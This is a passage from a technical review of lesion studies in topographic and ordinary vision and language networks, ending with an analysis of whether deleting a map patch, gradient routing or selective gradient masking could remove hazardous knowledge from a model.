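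They also report that a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates activations into a longer list of features, needed 11% fewer active features per image token at the strongest penalty. They are cautious about this result because accuracy explains much of the variation in the number of features. The numbers are also inconsistent, since the autoencoder they describe keeps 32 features active at a time but the reported averages are over 1,100. This result adds little evidence that capabilities are localized.

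### How much the patching result can support

Ranka and colleagues did not test whether patching the most active units was enough to make the network name the class, although they describe these units as more "causally sufficient". They measured the absolute change in the output scores, which counts decreases as well as increases. In a one-class version of the test, the average change at the strongest penalty was about 1.03 for the most active units and 0.38 for random ones. Even if a change of 1.03 entirely favoured the class, it would raise a probability of 1% to just under 3%. The units contribute to the answer, but a change of this size would rarely determine it.

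The comparison of the strongest penalty with none (p < 0.0001) also overstates the evidence. It treats 60 combinations of class and network as independent, but the 20 classes tested in each network share the same weights. Comparing the averages of the three networks at each setting gave p = 0.082. With only three networks, such a test can easily miss a real effect, and all three had a ratio above 2.5. The increase is probably real for these networks, but its size in new ones is uncertain.

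Results from smaller networks gave little support for this effect. With four layers instead of 12, the ratio was 1.19 without the penalty, 1.42 at a strength of 0.1 and 1.12 at a strength of 1. Ranka and colleagues trained only one four-layer network at each strength, and these networks differed from the larger ones in width, accuracy and training time as well as depth, so the reason for the weaker effect is unclear.

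### The lesion that neither study tried

Both studies found that a small set of units, chosen by their responses, can have a large effect on the output. In the patching study, influence became more concentrated in such a set as the smoothness penalty increased. Neither study silenced a contiguous region of the sheet, so it remains unknown whether the influence is also concentrated in one place.

Topo-Omni's code and weights are public, so other researchers could lesion a connected patch within the face cluster by setting its units to their average activations, then test recognition of individual people as well as of faces in general. The controls would be lesions to a patch of the same size elsewhere and to the same number of the twin's top face units. Successive layers lie next to each other on the sheet, so a patch that crosses a border would damage two layers, and researchers should compare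 it with a patch confined to one layer.

The networks of Ranka and colleagues would allow a more exhaustive search. A 4-by-4 block fits on their sheet in 273 positions, so an experimenter could silence each block in turn and record the accuracy for all 100 classes. If classes are localized, silencing some blocks should reduce accuracy on one class, or a few related ones, far more than on the others. This is unlikely, because the 16 most active units for a typical class are so widely scattered that no block could contain more than a few of them.

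## Selective deficits in vision networks that have no map

Neither Blauch and colleagues nor AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated their lesions in a network without a map, so their results don't show whether the map contributed to the selective deficits. Other researchers have lesioned ordinary vision networks, where nothing causes similar units to lie together, and also found that different lesions harm different abilities.

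An early example is *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, by Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022). They trained one convolutional network to recognise both individual faces and kinds of object. They then ranked its filters, each a feature detector copied across the whole picture, by their importance to each task. Removing the top face filters mainly harmed face recognition, and removing the top object filters mainly harmed object recognition. The two tasks largely shared the early layers and separated in the later ones.

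The network had no separate branches for the two tasks, and Dobs and colleagues set aside the question of where such filters would lie in space. They chose filters for their importance to face recognition, so removing them was bound to harm it. The more informative result is that object recognition suffered much less.

### A network trained without labels

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, chose units by their responses instead. They trained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs without labels. The network receives two distorted versions of each photograph, and the loss rewards similar outputs for both versions and output numbers that vary independently of one another. This trains the network to tell photographs apart without any reference in the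 loss to faces or other categories.

The localizer had 288 grey pictures of each of five kinds (faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters), plus 144 scrambled pictures. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded significantly more to faces than to each other kind separately, so no unit could belong to two groups. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units (about 1,460 of 4,096) were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained copy of the network, 14.6% were selective, but their selectivity was weaker and did not carry over to a second set of pictures.

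The network didn't output category labels, so Prince and colleagues froze it and trained a final layer to assign its activations to ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They penalised large weights in this layer, and about 85% of the weights ended up close to zero. The intact network had the right category among its top five 61.5% of the time. The results also held with an ordinary, fully connected final layer, which is evidence against the possibility that having so few working connections makes the deficits look cleaner than they are.

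They then set all the face-selective units in seven layers to zero, tested the network without retraining it, and did the same for the body, scene and word units. Accuracy on the ten categories most affected by the face lesion fell by 53.2 percentage points on average. When they silenced the scene units instead, accuracy on the same ten categories rose by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues picked the ten categories using half of the test pictures and measured the losses on the other half, so the contrast isn't due to chance in the selection. Five random guesses would include the right category 0.5% of the time, so the chance-corrected loss is at least 0.53, and higher if the intact network was less than perfect on these categories. The other three lesions produced similar contrasts.

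### How clean the deficits were

The face lesion most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of things often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The body lesion most affected animals and clothing, and the scene lesion most affected places and large objects. The word lesion most affected padlocks, wallets and dust jackets, but also insects, perhaps because ImageNet contains so little writing.

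ImageNet has no category for faces, so the experiment couldn't measure a loss of face recognition. It also seems unlikely that the silenced units distinguished between people. Prince and colleagues cite a finding by Dobs and colleagues that networks trained only to name objects do badly at identifying individuals, but leave open whether their own training method would do better with more faces. The face lesion removed something closer to an ability to process furry or human heads.

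The ten worst categories are also only 1% of the total, and they can show large losses even if the lesion does some harm to hundreds of others. To compare lesions across all 1,000 categories, Prince and colleagues correlated the per-category losses for each pair of lesions. The correlation was −0.21 between the face and scene lesions and averaged 0.02 over all pairs. Knowing which categories one lesion harmed therefore barely helps predict which ones another harmed.

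However, a correlation near zero doesn't rule out uniform harm, because a correlation ignores the average. If two lesions each took 20 points off every category, with some unrelated variation on top, their effects would still have a correlation near zero. The scene lesion can't have done uniform harm, since it slightly improved performance on the ten categories most sensitive to the face lesion.

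Part of the selectivity probably arises because AlexNet's units output zero whenever their summed input is negative, which makes zero a normal value for a unit when an image lacks the features it responds to. If a face unit is already near zero for a photograph of a beach, setting it to zero changes little. The results fit this explanation. The more strongly a category normally activated a group of units, the more accuracy it lost when they were set to zero, with an average correlation of −0.57. That accounts for about a third of the variation between categories, so strong activation is a useful but far from complete guide to a unit's importance. Transformers also pass negative values from layer to layer, so zeroing their units may do more damage to unrelated capabilities.

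Prince and colleagues also silenced random units, equal in number to the selective ones in every layer, and the losses no longer differed meaningfully between categories. But silencing only some of the face-selective units still produced an uneven pattern. The correlation between activation and loss was −0.61 for the full face lesion, −0.60 when they silenced the face units of a single late layer, and −0.54 when they silenced only the most selective 1% in each layer. They conclude that the deficits come from silencing similarly tuned units "regardless of their specific locations".

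The finding by Prince and colleagues is compatible with an older result that seems to contradict it. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes an experiment in which silencing single units showed little relationship between a unit's selectivity for one class and its importance to the network's accuracy. In a network with 1,000 equally common categories, a unit whose loss wiped out one category completely would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so it would count as unimportant. A single unit may also have near-copies that compensate for its loss, whereas Prince and colleagues removed whole groups. But the older result is still a reason for caution about localizers, because units with mixed preferences, which a localizer doesn't select, were just as likely to be critical.

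### Laying out a finished network on a sheet

In these experiments, training on varied photographs was enough to produce specialised units without a map, and silencing those units produced dissociable deficits. One should therefore expect roughly this kind of selective deficit in a topographic network even if the spatial penalty only rearranged the units.

The same holds when the lesion is a contiguous patch, since moving units without changing their connections doesn't change what the network computes. If an experimenter gathered AlexNet's face-selective units in one corner of a sheet, silencing that corner would cause the same deficit as silencing the scattered units.

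Arranging the units so that each category has its own block works for a few groups that don't overlap. But the dog breeds depend partly on the face units, and many other categories presumably share units too. No arrangement on a flat sheet can give each of 1,000 overlapping categories its own block. Training with a spatial penalty might make more categories separable by reducing the overlap, but a tidy map alone isn't evidence that it does.

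Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, added a map to an AlexNet already trained to name objects. They froze the network and fitted a 20 by 20 sheet of map units to the activations of its last layer before the output. Each map unit has 4,096 weights. For each photograph, the fitting procedure moves the weights of the best-matching map unit and its neighbours towards the photograph's activations, so nearby units end up with similar preferences.

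The finished sheet had face and scene regions, and a large-scale division between animals and inanimate objects. The division didn't appear when Doshi and Konkle fitted a sheet to an untrained network, so the map seems to show distinctions that the trained network had already learned. The finished sheet lacked some features of the brain's layout.

This sheet also shows that a region can exist without affecting behaviour. AlexNet's output layer takes its input from the original units, not from the sheet, so silencing the sheet's whole face region would not change any of the network's outputs.

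### What a map could still add

A map shows where a selective region begins and ends, which helps in simulating local interventions such as the electric currents of Mehrer and colleagues. Other lesions require only a list of selective units, and these units seem to carry much the same information whether or not the network has a map. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the most face-selective 10% of units to predict activity in part of the human fusiform face area. The predictions correlated with the recorded activity at 0.742 for Topo-Omni and 0.740 for its non-topographic twin. For a brain region selective for places, the correlations were 0.821 and 0.820. These correlations measure resemblance to the brain, so they don't show that a lesion would have the same effect in both networks, but they give no reason to expect a large difference.

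Knowing the units' positions on the map would be more useful if it revealed units that the localizer misses. Face recognition may depend on units inside the face region that failed the localizer's statistical test, for example because they respond preferentially only to profiles or children's faces. Results from the Interactive Topographic Network hint at this, since silencing a disc of units harmed performance on the preferred domain more than silencing the same number of the most selective units. An experimenter could compare the effect of silencing only the unselective units inside the face region with that of silencing an equal number of equally unselective units outside it. If the units inside mattered more for face recognition, the map would have provided causal information that the localizer did not.

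The spatial penalty might also concentrate a category's influence in fewer units. The patching experiment by Ranka and colleagues comes closest to testing this directly. Its ratios were 2.79 at the strongest penalty and 1.68 without one, but the experiment did not lesion a patch.

Their other measurements fit the idea that the penalty makes the most active units push the output in the same direction, wherever they lie. Capturing 95% of the variation in the units' activations took about 167 independent directions without the penalty, 158 with the middle penalty, and 142 with the strongest. The number of directions fell as the units' influence rose, but three settings are too few to show that one caused the other.

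The penalty also did not produce many units devoted to one class. Of the 384 units on a sheet, one (0.26%) scored above 0.5 on the selectivity scale without the penalty, and three (0.78%) did at the strongest setting.

No published study appears to have made the decisive comparison, which is to lesion topographic networks and their twins equally and score several abilities separately. The tests should include closely related abilities, such as recognising human faces and dog breeds. If, for the same loss on faces, the twins lost 30 points on dogs and the topographic networks lost only 10, that would be good evidence that the penalty had separated the two abilities. If both lost 30 points, the penalty would probably have changed only where the units lie.

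## Evidence from language networks

Rathi and colleagues found noun and verb regions in TopoLM but do not report lesioning them. Most lesion studies of language models use ordinary networks, whose units are not arranged on a sheet. Together, these maps and lesion studies suggest that silencing a patch might disrupt language as a whole, or knowledge about a broad class of words, but would probably not remove just one rule of grammar.

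### What the noun and verb regions contain

TopoLM's noun-verb map is far more clustered than its twin's (a Moran's I of 0.48 against 0.11). The test items came from a brain-imaging study and have "to" before each verb and "the" before each noun. The regions became more distinct when Rathi and colleagues left these words out, which suggests that the map doesn't only reflect them.

A second set of words gives more evidence about what the regions represent. It has 40 concrete nouns (such as "goose"), 40 concrete verbs ("knit"), 40 abstract nouns ("clue") and 40 abstract verbs ("heal"). The noun-verb preference had a Moran's I of 0.80 for concrete words but only 0.23 for abstract words. In the twin, the values were 0.11 and 0.12.

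The noun and verb regions seem to reflect mainly meaning, perhaps the difference between physical things and physical actions. If they represented the grammatical categories, they should separate "clue" from "heal" about as well as they separate "goose" from "knit", but they don't. Silencing the noun region would therefore be more likely to damage the network's information about objects than its ability to use nouns grammatically.

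The size of a sheet also limits how many abilities could have their own patch. A TopoLM sheet has 784 units, enough for 16 separate blocks of 7 by 7. BLiMP, a standard test of English grammar, has 67 subtests. If each tested a separate ability, a single sheet would have an average of fewer than 12 units for each. Different sheets could specialise in different abilities, but then an experimenter would have to search all 24 sheets.

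### Weaker maps for language and reasoning

Topo-Omni's language module has regions for broader abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues used three text localizers from brain research to look for units that respond to language, units involved in demanding reasoning, and units involved in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. As with the face units, the last column of the table converts each d′ into the chance that a unit responds more to a random item of the preferred kind than to a random item of the other kind.

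| Ability | Contrast | d′ | Chance of a larger response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences against non-words | 1.39 | 84% |
| Reasoning | Arithmetic against questions about stories | 0.54 | 65% |
| Theory of mind | False beliefs against outdated photographs | 0.15 | 54% |

The language units have a far stronger preference than the face units, whose d′ was 0.36, but the spatial penalty has less effect on the language units' layout. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured clustering within each connected group of selective units and found more clustering in Topo-Omni than in the twin for every localizer. The difference was large for visual and auditory categories but much smaller for language, reasoning and theory of mind.

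They attribute the difference to training. The spatial loss shaped Topo-Omni's sheet while the model processed video and sound, whereas these localizers use only text. This explanation is plausible, since TopoLM learned from text and has clear noun and verb regions. If it is right, training Topo-Omni on text as well should sharpen its language map.

Theory of mind might not be separable even with better clustering. The theory-of-mind units respond almost as strongly to a story about an outdated photograph as to one about a mistaken person. None passed the significance threshold used for the other localizers, so AlKhamissi and colleagues had to relax it. A patch of these units probably processes both kinds of story in much the same way. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested only visual categories by intervention, so the effect of silencing any of these three regions is unknown.

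### Silencing language units in ordinary models

In an ordinary language model, a very small lesion can disrupt language if it targets the right units. AlKhamissi et al. showed this in *The LLM Language Network*. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words and ranked its units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences. Then they silenced the most selective 0.125% to 1% of units in ten models. As a control, they silenced equal numbers of units drawn at random from the rest, three times per model.

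In a model with 131,072 units, such as Llama-3-8B, the smallest lesion removes about 164. Lesions of this proportion lowered scores on three sets of language tests, with an effect size (Cohen's d, the difference in scores divided by their typical spread) of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. The 1% lesion made the models incoherent. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the intact models all wrote "jumps over the lazy dog", but after the lesion, Mistral-7B repeated "fool". After random lesions, four of the five models shown still gave the right ending, and the fifth only replaced "dog" with "lamb".

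These results show that the models depend on the selected units, but they don't show that the units serve only language. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. A text-only model can't show this pattern, because it receives every problem as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't perform any verbal task.

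The 1% lesion harmed performance much more on judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a review is positive than on two tests of inference. The models may rely on other units for inference. They may also have been close to guessing on the inference tests before the lesion, which would have left them little accuracy to lose.

The lesions were also more drastic than lesioning a TopoLM patch would be. The units in this study are the outputs of whole transformer blocks, so each is one dimension of the residual stream, and silencing it erases everything that earlier layers have added to it. Silencing a TopoLM unit removes only what its own layer adds, so lesioning a patch with the same number of units should do less harm.

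The same method worked less reliably for reasoning and theory of mind. For reasoning, AlKhamissi and co-authors silenced the top 1% of units and tested the models on 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. They expected the damage to grow with difficulty, but found this clearly in only three of ten models. For theory of mind, they found specialised units in four of ten. Either these abilities don't depend on a small set of units in most models, or the localizer misses those units. It is quite possible that the theory of mind localizer misses them, since it has only ten stories of each kind.

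### How finely grammar divides

Two other studies looked for units with narrower roles. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used a localizer to find the units that respond most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. They found that these units causally support the models' performance on grammar, but that different types of agreement, in which one word has to match another in form, use the same units.

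If the same units handle several kinds of agreement, silencing them should impair all of those kinds, whether they form a patch or are scattered across the sheet. A spatial penalty could change that only by making the network learn to use separate units for each kind.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports how often silencing neurons tied to a part of speech changed a word's part of speech. For verbs, this happened in 46.3% of cases with the key neurons and 4.5% with random ones. For nouns the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%, and for adjectives 59.2% and 4.1%. The key neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but this comparison doesn't show whether the effects are selective. Testing that requires comparing categories, such as checking whether silencing the verb neurons spares the nouns.

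### Damage by component and depth

Lesions can also target a type of component instead of a set of selective units. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tested five models of about 1 billion parameters. Each lesion set between 25% and 100% of the weights to zero in one of seven matrices in a single layer, four in the attention mechanism and three in the feed-forward part. They made 2,528 lesions and gave the lesioned models a text-based test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Another language model checked each answer for 21 symptoms, such as missing function words or unclear meaning.

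The main comparison was between attention and feed-forward lesions in the same model and layer, with the same share of weights removed. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention lesions and 59.4% after feed-forward lesions. Feed-forward lesions led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic answers, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms.

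The two kinds of lesion produced reliably different mixtures of symptoms, but the difference was small. Roll and colleagues measured the distance between the two lists of symptom rates as 3.73 percentage points. A difference of about 0.8 points in each of the 21 symptoms would give the same distance. When they removed the whole matrix, the distance rose to 8.05 points. The difference remained when they matched the lesions for the total number of symptoms, so it doesn't only reflect one kind of damage being more severe. Neither kind removed one linguistic ability and spared the rest.

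The depth of the damage had a clearer effect. Missing function words and word endings were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and most problems with meaning after damage to the first half of the network. False starts and errors resembling slips in pronunciation peaked about 60% of the way through. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. So a lesion's layer may matter as much as its position on the sheet, and testing patches in only one layer could miss an ability that depends on another.

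Larger models were harder to damage. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing a whole matrix from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. Symptoms appeared only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once. A patch is much smaller than a whole matrix, so lesioning a patch on a single sheet of a large model might have no measurable effect, even if the ability is concentrated in similar patches on many sheets.

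### Imitating two kinds of aphasia

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried to produce deficits in the same model that resemble Broca's aphasia, in which people speak haltingly and ungrammatically, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which they speak fluently but make little sense. They trained copies of a model on transcripts from each group and ranked the model's units by how much they contributed to learning each style. They then damaged up to 2% of the top-ranked units in the original model by overwriting their weights with random numbers. As a control, they damaged the same number of randomly chosen units.

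They did this in two related models. OLMo is an ordinary transformer, and its units were the hidden dimensions of the feed-forward layers. OLMoE divides each feed-forward layer into 64 "experts", separate groups of hidden dimensions, and uses only eight experts for each token. Its units were whole experts. There are 1,024 experts in total, so 2% is about 20.

The outcome was a score out of 100, based on the text items of a clinical aphasia test. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, just above the cutoff of 93.8 for aphasia. Scores fell steadily as the damage increased, and fell further with targeted than with random damage. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions ended at similarly low scores, and the two sets of units were important for much the same aspects of grammar. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster than the Broca lesion did.

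Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that experts make the two deficits easier to separate. The total score supports that only weakly, because it adds up speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so one lesion can lower it faster than another just by doing more damage of the same kind. Random damage is also a lenient control, since units that contribute heavily to learning any new text would rank high for both groups of patients. The experts' different grammar profiles are better evidence, though they describe which units were chosen and not what the models lost.

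Even if experts do help, the result may not apply to patches. A router sends each token to only some experts, so an expert's units are all used or skipped together, and are often skipped. Nothing turns the units in a patch on and off together like this.

Roll and colleagues also found that the effects of some lesions resemble some types of human aphasia more than others, but they consider the differences much larger than the similarities. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the damaged models' answers and 10.9% of the human texts, while trouble finding words appeared in 0.3% and 22.2%, respectively. In a smaller set scored by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. The models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages repetition and may explain part of the gap.

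The multilingual lesions by Cui and colleagues provide the best hint of a selective loss, since damaging one language's weights mainly worsened the match to brain activity for that language. But those weights were spread across the layers, so the loss was not local, and it was measured only in the match to brain activity, not in language ability.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these lesions removed a connected region of a sheet, and neither did the "lesions" in which Deb and colleagues deleted small weights from anywhere in their TopoNets. TopoLM would suit a direct test well because it has a map at every layer, a matched twin and public code. Training took five days on four GPUs. At that rate, a four-GPU machine could train three copies of TopoLM and three twins from different random starting weights in about a month.

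The experimenter could begin without a localizer by dividing each of the 24 sheets into 16 blocks of 7 by 7 units and silencing each block in turn, for a total of 384 lesions per network. To silence a unit, the experimenter would set it to its average activation on ordinary text.

Damaging a single block may do little harm, because other layers can supply the same information, so the experimenter should also damage several sheets together. On each sheet, a localizer would find the unit most selective for, say, concrete nouns, and the experimenter would grow a connected patch of 49 units from it. Silencing these patches on one, six, 12 and then all 24 sheets would show whether the deficit stays selective as it gets worse. The largest lesion removes 1,176 units, or 6.25% of the total.

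Strictly, this largest lesion is 24 separate patches, since each layer has its own sheet. Rathi and colleagues list the separate sheets as a limitation of TopoLM because, in a simulation of electrical stimulation, the current couldn't spread beyond a single layer's map. Topo-Omni's continuous sheet avoids this problem, but its clustering for language is weaker, so it would be better to test it second.

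The experimenter could test grammar with BLiMP. Each item is a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the network is right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. TopoLM scores 71% and its twin 76%, where guessing would score 50%. A ten-point drop is therefore a chance-corrected loss of 0.48 for TopoLM and 0.38 for the twin. The experimenter should leave out subtests on which either intact network is close to guessing.

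Knowledge tests should use the same format as grammar tests, so that a failure to process the question isn't mistaken for a loss of knowledge. For example, the network could compare "A goose has feathers" with "A goose has wheels" to test knowledge, and with "A goose have feathers" to test grammar. The facts should cover objects, physical actions and abstract ideas. If TopoLM's map reflects meaning, silencing the noun patches should mainly impair knowledge about objects and leave subject-verb agreement intact.

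The controls would be lesions of an equal number of scattered units on the same sheets, of patches elsewhere, and of the most selective units in both TopoLM and the twin. The cutoffs in the table are suggestions, but the experimenter should fix them before seeing the results.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Noun patches cause a loss of at least 0.5 on object facts and at most 0.1 on every other test, other patches do the reverse, and the twin's selective units cause more spillover | Localized, and the spatial penalty helped to separate the abilities |
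| The patches are just as selective, but so are the twin's scattered units | Localized on the sheet, but the penalty changed only where the units lie |
| Each patch harms one ability most and others by 0.2 to 0.4 | Graded specialization |
| The losses depend on how many units are silenced and not on where they are | Distributed |

The last result would count as evidence only if it held for lesions across many sheets. If every type of agreement failed together, that wouldn't be evidence against localization. Based on Kryvosheieva and colleagues' findings, the types are probably one ability in the network, so a lesion that removed them all but spared object facts would still have removed a single ability.

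## Whether a patch could be cut out to remove hazardous knowledge

Unlearning demands more of a lesion than a selective deficit. Suppose silencing TopoLM's noun patches made it much worse at facts about objects and at nothing else. It might still get some of the facts right, and someone with a copy of the network might be able to train the rest back in quickly. An engineer who wants to delete a patch to remove, say, knowledge of how to make a virus more infectious needs four conditions to hold:

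1. The patch holds the whole mechanism, so the rest of the network can't produce the knowledge without it.
2. The patch holds little else.
3. The map separates the hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge of the same field, such as how vaccines work.
4. Brief retraining doesn't restore what the network lost.

Smoothness penalties don't guarantee any of these. They reward similarity between neighbouring units but don't stop similar units from forming elsewhere. In the TDANN, the penalty compares only units in the same neighbourhood, so having two groups of virology units at opposite ends of a sheet would add nothing to the loss. In a network like TopoLM, which has a separate sheet for each layer, removing a mechanism that spans several layers would take several cuts. The penalty also doesn't reserve a patch for one purpose, as the spillover between domains in the Interactive Topographic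 Network showed.

Retraining may restore a capability more easily after a patch lesion than after other kinds of removal. The earlier layers still compute everything the patch used as input, the later layers still have the weights that read its output, and the surrounding units probably respond much as the lost ones did. A little training might be enough for those units to take over the patch's function, though nobody seems to have measured this. The engineer would also have to delete the patch's weights, because anyone who has the model file can switch silenced units back on.

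The remaining condition is that hazardous knowledge be separated from harmless knowledge of the same field. A smoothness penalty is more likely to interfere with this condition than with the others.

### Topics that share a stretch of the map

A simple model shows why. Suppose each topic is spread along a line of units as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the engineer deletes every unit within a certain distance of the hazardous topic's centre. The table gives the share of each topic this removes.

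| Units deleted | Hazardous topic | Harmless topic centred 3 away | Harmless topic centred 10 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 of the centre | 38% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| Within 2 | 68% | 30% | under 0.1% |
| Within 4 | 95% | 69% | 0.1% |
| Within 6 | 99.7% | 93% | 2% |

If the harmless topic is 10 away from the hazardous one, the engineer can remove 95% of the hazardous topic with almost no damage to the harmless one. If it is 3 away, the same cut destroys more than two-thirds of the harmless topic, and a smaller cut leaves much of the hazardous topic in place.

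Moving the cut away from the harmless topic helps a little. Deleting everything on the hazardous side of a boundary 3.3 units from the hazardous topic's centre also removes 95% of that topic, along with 56% of the nearby harmless one. No other region removes as much hazardous material with less harmless material, because the ratio of hazardous to harmless material falls steadily along the line towards the harmless topic. A real sheet has two dimensions, which makes the hazardous topic harder to cover. A disc of radius 4 would remove only 86% of it, and removing 95% would require a radius of about 4.9.

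The model assumes that performance on a topic falls in proportion to the units the topic loses, which may be too pessimistic. If a topic keeps working until fewer than 20% of its units are left, the cut at distance 4 would disable the hazardous topic, which keeps 5%, and spare the nearby one, which keeps 31%. But the engineer can't count on the threshold being between those two figures, and the surviving 5% might make the hazardous topic easier to retrain.

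A smoothness penalty is probably more likely to put hazardous knowledge near related harmless knowledge than far from it, because a text about how a virus spreads shares much of its vocabulary with a text about how a vaccine stops it. The penalty would more easily put virology far from poetry, but deleting virology without harming poetry is the easier problem. TopoLM also clusters abstract words much less than concrete ones, so an abstract distinction, such as the one between dangerous and harmless uses of the same facts, may not appear on the map at all.

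### How researchers test for removal

*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes two established benchmarks. TOFU contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. In one version, a model that has learned about all 200 must forget 20 and remember the other 180. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge that a model picked up in ordinary training, which is closer to the real problem.

Neither is a complete test of the four conditions. According to Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, existing benchmarks include no active attempts to extract the deleted information from the model and no harmless questions close in meaning to the deleted material. Their extension, WMDP++, adds both.

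Even separating hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge is hard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested for harmless biology knowledge with high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genomics because those topics overlapped too much with WMDP's biology questions. An engineer who scored a patch lesion this way could destroy much harmless virology knowledge without noticing. The researchers also found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's four-option biology questions right, so they removed questions that models could guess.

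To test whether the knowledge is gone, researchers retrain the model on a sample of the deleted material and compare how quickly it recovers with how quickly a model that never saw the material learns it from scratch. After many unlearning methods, the first model recovers the knowledge much faster than the second model learns it. A common example is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal activations while other text produces the usual ones.

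### Assigning knowledge to a place during training

With a smoothness penalty, training determines where each capability forms in the network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose the location themselves. Ordinary training computes a gradient for every example, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. Gradient routing blocks or rescales parts of the gradient depending on the example, so that text about viruses, for example, changes only certain weights.

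In ordinary training, the chain rule passes the gradient backwards from the loss L through each value v that the network computes. Gradient routing adds a factor α to every step:

∂L/∂v = Σᵤ α(v,u) × ∂L/∂u × ∂u/∂v

The sum covers the values u that the network computes directly from v. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 for some link, the example can't change any weights through that link. α doesn't change the network's answer to the example, because it affects only the updates.

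For unlearning, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure called expand, route and ablate. They first add units with random weights to certain layers, then train the whole network from scratch to predict the next token. On chosen tokens in the material to be forgotten, they lower the learning rate of the original units in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that most of the learning happens in the new units. Finally, they delete the new units and briefly fine-tune the remaining network on harmless text to repair the general damage.

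The researchers tested whether cutting out a patch could remove knowledge from a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They tried to make the model forget stories containing "forest", "tree", "woodland" or their plurals, which made up 20% of the training data. To measure whether the removal lasted, they retrained the model on 64 of these stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached on others. They repeated the experiment in at least five training runs and compared the procedure with RMU and with data filtering, which trains a new model without these stories.

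When every forbidden story had a label, RMU raised the loss on them the most, but retraining on 64 of the stories undid most of the rise. Data filtering resisted retraining best. Expand, route and ablate had a higher loss than RMU after retraining, partly because it had damaged the model more generally. Once Cloud and colleagues corrected for that damage, the two methods were about equal. So with perfect labels, assigning the knowledge to a known place brought no clear advantage over RMU, though combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

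When some labels were missing, expand, route and ablate beat every other method, including filtering, both before and after retraining. The experimenters treated unlabelled forest stories as harmless, so a model trained with filtering still learned from them. Expand, route and ablate also worsened performance on the other stories, and the loss grew with the amount of text the experimenters routed.

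Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. Routing the labelled forest stories creates units that also help to predict unlabelled ones, which leaves fewer errors for the rest of the network to learn from. Knowledge about forests therefore gathers in the chosen units even when it comes from unlabelled stories. A smoothness penalty provides no such starting point, because it doesn't specify which units should learn about forests.

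They also tried a 0.7-billion-parameter model, routing only 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those units, fine-tuned the model on general web text for 32 steps, and then retrained it for 20 steps on two examples of virology text. The table gives the prediction loss at each stage. The last column uses the retraining step with the lowest virology loss.

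| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The deletion itself harmed general text slightly more than virology. Virology fared worse only after the repair, when its loss remained 0.182 above its starting point, compared with 0.032 for general text. These increases correspond to rises in perplexity of about 20% and 3%. The result held with the 20 routed tokens excluded from the score, which supports absorption, but a 20% rise is much smaller than would be expected from a model that knows no virology.

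### Imperfect labels and larger models

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this with selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and feed-forward units for the material to be forgotten. Text labelled hazardous can update only these parts. When training on text labelled harmless, they set the reserved parts to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero permanently.

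In one test, a 64-million-parameter model was trained on English and Spanish stories, and then part of it was removed to eliminate its Spanish. A fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By that measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the part that was kept, whereas all of it leaks with data filtering.

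A harder test used 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. The labels came from Wikipedia's article classifier, so they were realistically imprecise, and articles on other topics also contained some biology. Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with two filtered ones. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. They then retrained each model until it was as good at biology as an unfiltered one.

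| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

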